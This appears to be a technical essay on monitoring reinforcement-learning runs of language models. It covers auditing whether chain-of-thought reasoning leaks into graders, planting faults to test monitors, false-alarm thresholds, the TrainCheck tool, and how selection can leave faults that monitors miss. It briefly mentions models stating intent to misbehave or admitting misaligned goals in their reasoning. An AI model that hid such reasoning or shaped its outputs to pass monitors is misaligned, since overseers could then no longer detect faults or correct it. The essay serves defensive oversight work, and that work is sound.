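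The argument depends on how much training such a small share represents, which the reviewer miscalculates. The product of 1.5% and 0.1% is 1.5 in 100,000, not 1.5 in 10,000. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses it might have, the corrected share is 150 million tokens, or about 19,000 rollouts of 8,000 tokens each. The correction weakens the reviewer's claim that this amount could exceed the training in almost all research on how quickly monitorability degrades, but the amount is still not negligible. Arora and Zanette's runs used about 26,000 rollouts each and cut reasoning length by up to half, although the length pressure applied to every correct rollout in those runs.

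Other criticisms don't depend on that figure. Different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds, and OpenAI's experiments didn't test whether rare admissions of misaligned goals disappear. The scale of the training is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check how much pressure it applied. The reviewer found OpenAI's case reasonable if the undisclosed facts support it, but thought it wouldn't convince someone who suspects selective reporting. Before publication, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

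Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed chains of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitorability. The post, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping training pressure off its chains of thought, citing how openly its models described their intent to misbehave. The examples came from o3 and may have been sound evidence about that model, but reading its reasoning could not show what graders received in other runs.

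### Auditing what feeds the reward

Output statistics would probably not have revealed this fault. If the graders gave 0.1 less reward, on average, to the 1.5% of rollouts whose reasoning they saw, the mean reward would fall by 0.0015. Chance alone moves the mean by about 0.0055 in a batch of 8,192 rollouts, if rewards are 0 or 1 and half the rollouts are right. The fault is obvious in the graders' inputs, and a check of 300 randomly chosen rollouts would include at least one affected rollout about 99% of the time.

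To check whether the chain of thought reaches a grader, developers first list every program and model whose output enters the reward, and log the exact text each one receives. They can then search for long passages that appear in both a rollout's reasoning and a grader's input but not in the final answer. The search should cover each grader and data source separately, because a random sample of the whole run could miss a grader that only a few prompts use.

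Reasoning can affect the reward unintentionally if the program that checks answers also reads it. The parser described earlier accepts any response containing the right number, so it would also give credit for a number that the model considered and rejected. Other effects on the reward are deliberate, such as a length penalty on the whole response or the reward in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* for reasoning in the language of the prompt. The list should record which effects the team intended.

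A swap test shows whether the reasoning affects the score through an unintended path. The team keeps each final answer, replaces the reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another rollout, and grades the response again. If the task reward should depend only on the answer, a deterministic grader must return exactly the same score. For a language model grader, whose scores vary between runs, Redwood Research suggests comparing graders with and without access to the reasoning, and dividing the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of rewards during training. Because an average can hide a large effect on a few rollouts, the team should also read the cases with the largest differences.

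The audit should also check what happens to the score after grading. A team can regrade a few hundred stored rollouts with separate code and correlate the new scores, rollout by rollout, with the task rewards the trainer used to compute advantages. Within groups that have both right and wrong answers, a flipped sign gives a correlation of −1, and shuffled scores give one near zero. A positive correlation well below 1 suggests that the parser rejects some correct answers. These results are the same whether or not a control is holding length or entropy steady.

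The audit needs repeating whenever someone adds a grader or changes a prompt template, preferably before the run starts, since OpenAI's scan found the problem only after training. The audit doesn't show whether the intended reward is good. For example, the reward for OpenAI's Nerdy personality could have passed every check here and still favoured responses that mentioned goblins.

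## Testing the monitors with planted faults

A team can test its monitors by deliberately planting faults in small training runs and counting how many the monitors catch. Software engineers call this mutation testing. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to reinforcement learning, using faults modelled on real bugs from code repositories.

RFT-FaultBench is a close published example for language models. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted 16 types of fault in 768 short runs on an arithmetic task and added 11 healthy runs. Their detector caught 79% of the runs with obvious faults and 59% of those with subtle ones. These figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because the benchmark kept a faulty run only if its logged statistics showed the expected symptom. This excluded faults that don't show up in the statistics,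 which are the main worry when controls are active. The paper also doesn't compare runs with and without length or entropy controls. The procedure below, which is a proposal rather than an established method, adds that comparison.

### Step 1: small runs in a two-by-two design

Each small run has the length and entropy controls on or off, and a known fault present or absent. Every statistic then has four averages. With invented numbers for response length:

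| | No fault | Fault | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls off | 6,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 1,000 |
| Controls on | 5,000 tokens | 5,100 tokens | 100 |

The controls hide 90% of the shift. If run averages have a standard deviation of 200 tokens and each cell has four runs, the 900-token difference between the two shifts has a standard error of 200. With one run per cell, the standard error is 400, and the estimate is too noisy to rely on. The same calculation applies to every other statistic on the dashboard, including control effort, which should shift most when the controls are on.

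Four faults cover quite different parts of the code:

| Fault | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Flipped reward sign | Replace each task reward r with 1 − r before adding any length penalty |
| Random rewards on 10% of prompts | Pick a fixed tenth of the prompts and shuffle the scores within each of their groups |
| Parser that rejects one answer format | Mark every answer written as a fraction wrong |
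| Wrong loss mask | Include the prompt or retrieved text in the loss, and compute the dashboard averages with the same mask |

Replacing the reward r with 1 − r gives the same advantages as −r but keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so a range check can't catch it. The parser fault may fade during the run. If the model can write 0.5 instead of a fraction, it learns to do so, the rejected answers disappear and the statistics return to normal. A monitor can then catch the fault only in the early steps.

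Each fault should be planted at more than one strength, because testing only full-strength faults can make an alarm look much better than it is. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four simulated control tasks and altered values passing between the simulator and the trainer. When they altered every value, an alarm on the learning curve caught 33% to 48% of the runs, depending on the task. When they altered 10% of the values or fewer, it caught at most one run in ten.

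A missed fault is not always harmful. Of the 728 altered runs that got past both of Gou and Lu's learning-curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy ones. A team should therefore grade every small run's final model with a separate, trusted grader, and worry most about monitors that miss harmful faults. Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold for sparse rewards, which RLVR has.

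Old bugs also make good planted faults, because a team can reintroduce them by undoing the fix. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured the effects of two bugs in the OpenRLHF training library on supervised fine-tuning. Fixing how the code averaged the loss moved the mean benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, within the noise, and fixing the optimiser brought it to 53.4. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a one-line error in TRL's GRPO code that, in one correction term, replaced each token's probability ratio with an average over the sequence. The loss still fell and the model seemed to improve. Because a team can overfit its alarms to the faults it tunes them on, it is sensible to tune the monitors on the four faults in the table and keep bugs like these for a final test.

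### Step 2: detection delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. Some faults should start partway through a run and others at step 0, which leaves no healthy period for comparison. Whoever reads the dashboard shouldn't know which runs are faulty.

The median delay is misleading on its own. Suppose one monitor catches 3 of 10 faulty runs after about 8 steps, and another catches 9 of 10 after about 40. The first has the shorter median only because the runs it missed have no delay to count. Reporting the share of runs caught within a fixed window, say 100 steps, avoids this. Alarms raised before the fault begins count as false alarms.

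The team should write down what counts as a detection before looking at any faulty run. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) compared several definitions and found that whether a planted fault counts as caught can depend on the definition used.

Short runs can't test for slow failures. The runs in RFT-FaultBench average about 20 steps for obvious faults and 36 for subtle ones, but Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. A few of the small runs should be much longer than the rest.

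Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate takes many healthy runs. The RFT-FaultBench detector has a precision of 99.6%, so almost every alarm was correct, but the test had 29 obviously faulty runs for each healthy one. That precision works out to one false alarm in only 11 healthy runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 41%.

### Step 3: thresholds for many monitors at once

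False alarms accumulate across monitors, as they do across the split averages. With 20 independent monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). A team that checks at every step of a healthy 1,000-step run would see alarms at about 180 steps. Requiring two monitors to go off at the same check cuts the chance to 1.7%, but misses any fault that moves only one statistic. It also works only if the monitors are independent. Entropy and mean token probability, for instance, usually move together and should count as one monitor.

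A threshold based on whole runs deals with correlation automatically. For each healthy run with the controls on, the team converts every reading into standard deviations from the healthy average at that step, and records the largest deviation by any monitor at any step. The alarm threshold is the highest of these values. If the next healthy run is comparable to the n earlier ones, its chance of exceeding the threshold is

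$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

so a 5% rate takes 19 healthy runs. With five runs the rate is 17%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tests failure monitors for robots, similarly notes that five calibration runs can't set a 10% threshold, and reports no false-alarm rate for its real robots.

The threshold is valid only for runs as long as the small runs. If those last 200 steps, a 4,000-step run contains 20 stretches of that length, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 64% if the stretches are independent. A single alarm should therefore prompt someone to read rollouts, not to stop the run.

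Calibrating a detector on healthy runs is worth the effort. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues removed this calibration from their detector, the share of obvious faults it caught fell from 79% to 12%.

### Step 4: branches with the controls off

During the real run, the team copies a checkpoint, including the optimiser state, and trains the copy for perhaps 20 steps without the length penalty and entropy bonus, and with both clipping bounds back at 0.2. The token cap stays in place. The team compares the copy with the main run's next 20 steps, which use the same prompts with the controls on. Both versions then answer a fixed set of test prompts, and the team deletes the copy.

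Suppose that at step 500, after an audit of the rewards found nothing wrong, the copy's responses end up 300 tokens longer than the main run's. At step 2,000 the gap is 1,200 tokens, so the controls are suppressing four times as much length as before. This increase may not show up in the control effort alone, because the number of tokens that a given penalty removes changes as the model learns.

A healthy model also drifts when a penalty is removed, so the reference should be an earlier healthy branch rather than zero. A bug present from the start affects both branches and may cancel out, in which case only a branch from a different run, or the small runs, can expose it. A larger gap can also have the same harmless causes as a rising coefficient, such as new data.

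*TrainSDC* (2026) makes a similar comparison for hardware faults. It flips bits during continued training of a small language model and compares the result with a range of fault-free runs. Some faults left a lasting deviation, while others caused a large peak that mostly disappeared with further training. This suggests plotting all 20 steps and running perhaps three branches with different random seeds to see how much healthy branches vary. The team should first try the branch test on its small faulty runs, because the test may not separate them from healthy ones.

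### Cost, and whether small runs predict large ones

Suppose the real run trains a 30-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps, and each small run trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with an eighth of the batch. If compute scales with parameters times tokens, a small run uses 1/3,200 of the real run's compute. Twenty healthy runs with the controls on, four with them off, and 64 faulty runs (four faults at two strengths, controls on and off, four runs each) make 88 runs, which together use 2.8% of the real run's compute. Running a 20-step branch every 500 steps adds 4%, and running three branches each time adds 12%. Branches use somewhat more compute than this if responses get longer without the penalty.

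A much quicker test to run first is a tutorial from rlwatch, a small open-source monitoring library. It trains GPT-2 with a deliberately wrong learning rate until entropy collapses and the alert goes off, which takes about five minutes on a laptop. This shows that the alert is connected, but not that it would detect a corrupted objective, because a wrong learning rate doesn't change the objective.

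There is little reason to expect thresholds to carry over from small models to large ones. Normal entropy can change thirtyfold with the clipping bounds alone, larger models tolerate truncation better, and random rewards help some model families and hurt others. However, a monitor that misses a fault in a small model may also miss it in a large one, especially when the reason is arithmetic. For example, a gradient norm doesn't change when the sign flips. Running part of the experiment at two sizes, say 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, is a reasonable check. If the monitors rank differently at the two sizes, neither ranking should be assumed to hold at a third size.

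The most direct way to test the monitors is to plant faults in a branch of the real run. Training for 20 steps with a flipped reward adds 0.5% to a 4,000-step run, and testing all four faults adds 2%. This tests the monitors with the actual model, controls and thresholds, but it only covers faults that show up within 20 steps.

### Checking the program instead of the curves

Another approach is to check that the training code follows the same rules as correct training code. TrainCheck, a University of Michigan tool presented at the OSDI 2025 systems conference, infers these rules automatically. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes how it works.

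TrainCheck runs training programs believed to be correct, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser. It uses these recordings to fill in a set of templates for rules. One template requires two values to match, another requires a call to contain a certain event (for example, an optimiser step must change the weights), and another requires calls to happen in a certain order. For each candidate rule, the tool looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

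In 2022, a bug went unnoticed for 10 days during the training of the language model BLOOM-176B, which took three and a half months on 384 GPUs. The GPUs split most of the model's layers between them, but each kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. The optimiser mistakenly clipped the gradients for these layers on the first GPU only. If the gradient norm was 4 and the limit was 1, the first GPU shrank the gradient to a quarter while the others used it whole. The copies became different without any visible change in loss or accuracy. The developers found the bug while investigating another error, and the repair took at least nine more days.

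A rule that weights must match across GPUs fails 38 times for each time it holds, because most layers are split across GPUs. TrainCheck inferred from a run on two GPUs that the rule applies only to weights that have the same name on different GPUs and are not marked as split. In a reproduction of the bug, the faulty clipping began in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one iteration. Detectors that watched loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught two. TrainCheck's false-positive rate stayed below 2% when it learned its rules from five or six programs of the same kind. It can still raise many alarms because it has thousands of rules. In one real bug report, where it had learned its rules from a single unrelated tutorial, 48 of 100 violations were irrelevant, though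 Jiang and colleagues found them easy to dismiss. With 100 rules active, the median slowdown over nine programs was 2%, but one toy program took 63% longer.

These results are much stronger than any available for curve-based monitors. Here small runs clearly help with large ones, because the rule that copies must match is exact and holds at any scale, whereas the normal level of entropy can change with scale.

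### Objective faults that such rules miss

TrainCheck would probably miss all four planted faults. A flipped reward passes through the same functions in the same order as a correct one, and every GPU receives the same wrong number. The faulty parser runs as written, and a wrong mask can have the right shape. The tool also doesn't track plain Python numbers, which rewards often are, and it stores only a fingerprint of each tensor, so it can't check whether the values are sensible. One of the two errors it missed was a miscalculated number of training steps. If every tutorial contains the same mistake, the mistake becomes part of the tool's rules. None of the four groups of programs in the false-positive test involved reinforcement learning.

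Gou and Lu's best check is better suited to reward faults. They compared a record kept at the simulator with one kept at the trainer, step by step. This caught all 585 altered runs on which they used it, with no false alarms, and added a median of 3% to training time on one task. The check was certain to catch these faults by design, because each one was a difference between the two records. In RLVR, the grader would record each rollout's identifier and score, and the trainer would record the identifier and the task reward it used. Comparing these records would expose shuffled scores or a flipped sign, as the regrading audit would, but at every step and for every rollout.

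It would not expose a parser that rejects fractions, because both records would contain the same wrong score. The grader itself needs to be tested with right answers in every format and with wrong answers that might pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in graders, such as accepting the first number in a response, and found that simple search reliably turned up wrong answers with high scores. Testing the grader requires no training run, so it should come before the two-by-two design.

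### Keeping monitors out of the objective

A monitor that passes these tests stays useful only while nothing in training pushes on it. The team should keep a table of where each statistic enters the run, and update it with every change to the configuration. For a typical run it might begin like this:

| Statistic | Reward | Loss | Data filter | Checkpoint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Penalty | Averaging | Truncated rollouts dropped | No |
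| Token entropy | No | Bonus | No | No |
| Engine disagreement | No | No | Worst responses dropped | No |
| Validation accuracy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Repetition | No | No | No | No |
| Pass@8 on a private problem set | No | No | No | No |

At least two or three statistics should have "No" in all four columns. Having someone outside the training team read them on a fixed schedule helps reduce the temptation to adjust settings in response. A statistic with "No" in all four columns can still change when a control is applied. The healthy small runs can be used to check this, because an unaffected statistic should have about the same average with the controls on and off. Repetition may well fail this test, because a length penalty discourages loops.

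One objection is that this separation can't last, because a monitor is useful only if someone acts on it, and stopping bad runs selects for runs that look good on the monitor. Suppose 10 of 100 runs have a fault, and a monitor with no false alarms catches half of them. After the team stops those five, 5 of the remaining 95 have faults that the monitor misses. All 95 have normal readings, so a normal reading gives no further evidence that a surviving run is sound.

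This is correct, but it isn't a reason to ignore the alarm, because the share of faulty runs fell from 10% to 5.3%. Selection is also much weaker than training on a statistic, because it only chooses among a few existing runs, while training adjusts the weights at every step to improve the reading. But selection gets stronger with repetition. A team that changes settings until the alarm stops is optimising the monitor's reading by hand, and may end up with a fault that the monitor can't detect. After an alarm, the team should look for the cause and fix it, or record the restart as unexplained if it finds no cause.

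The team uses the held-back statistics to check the runs that survive selection. Because these statistics played no part in the selection, they can still help the team find some of the five remaining faulty runs. Once the team uses one of them to stop a run or pick a checkpoint, that statistic's entry in the last column changes to "Yes", and the team has to hold back another in its place.
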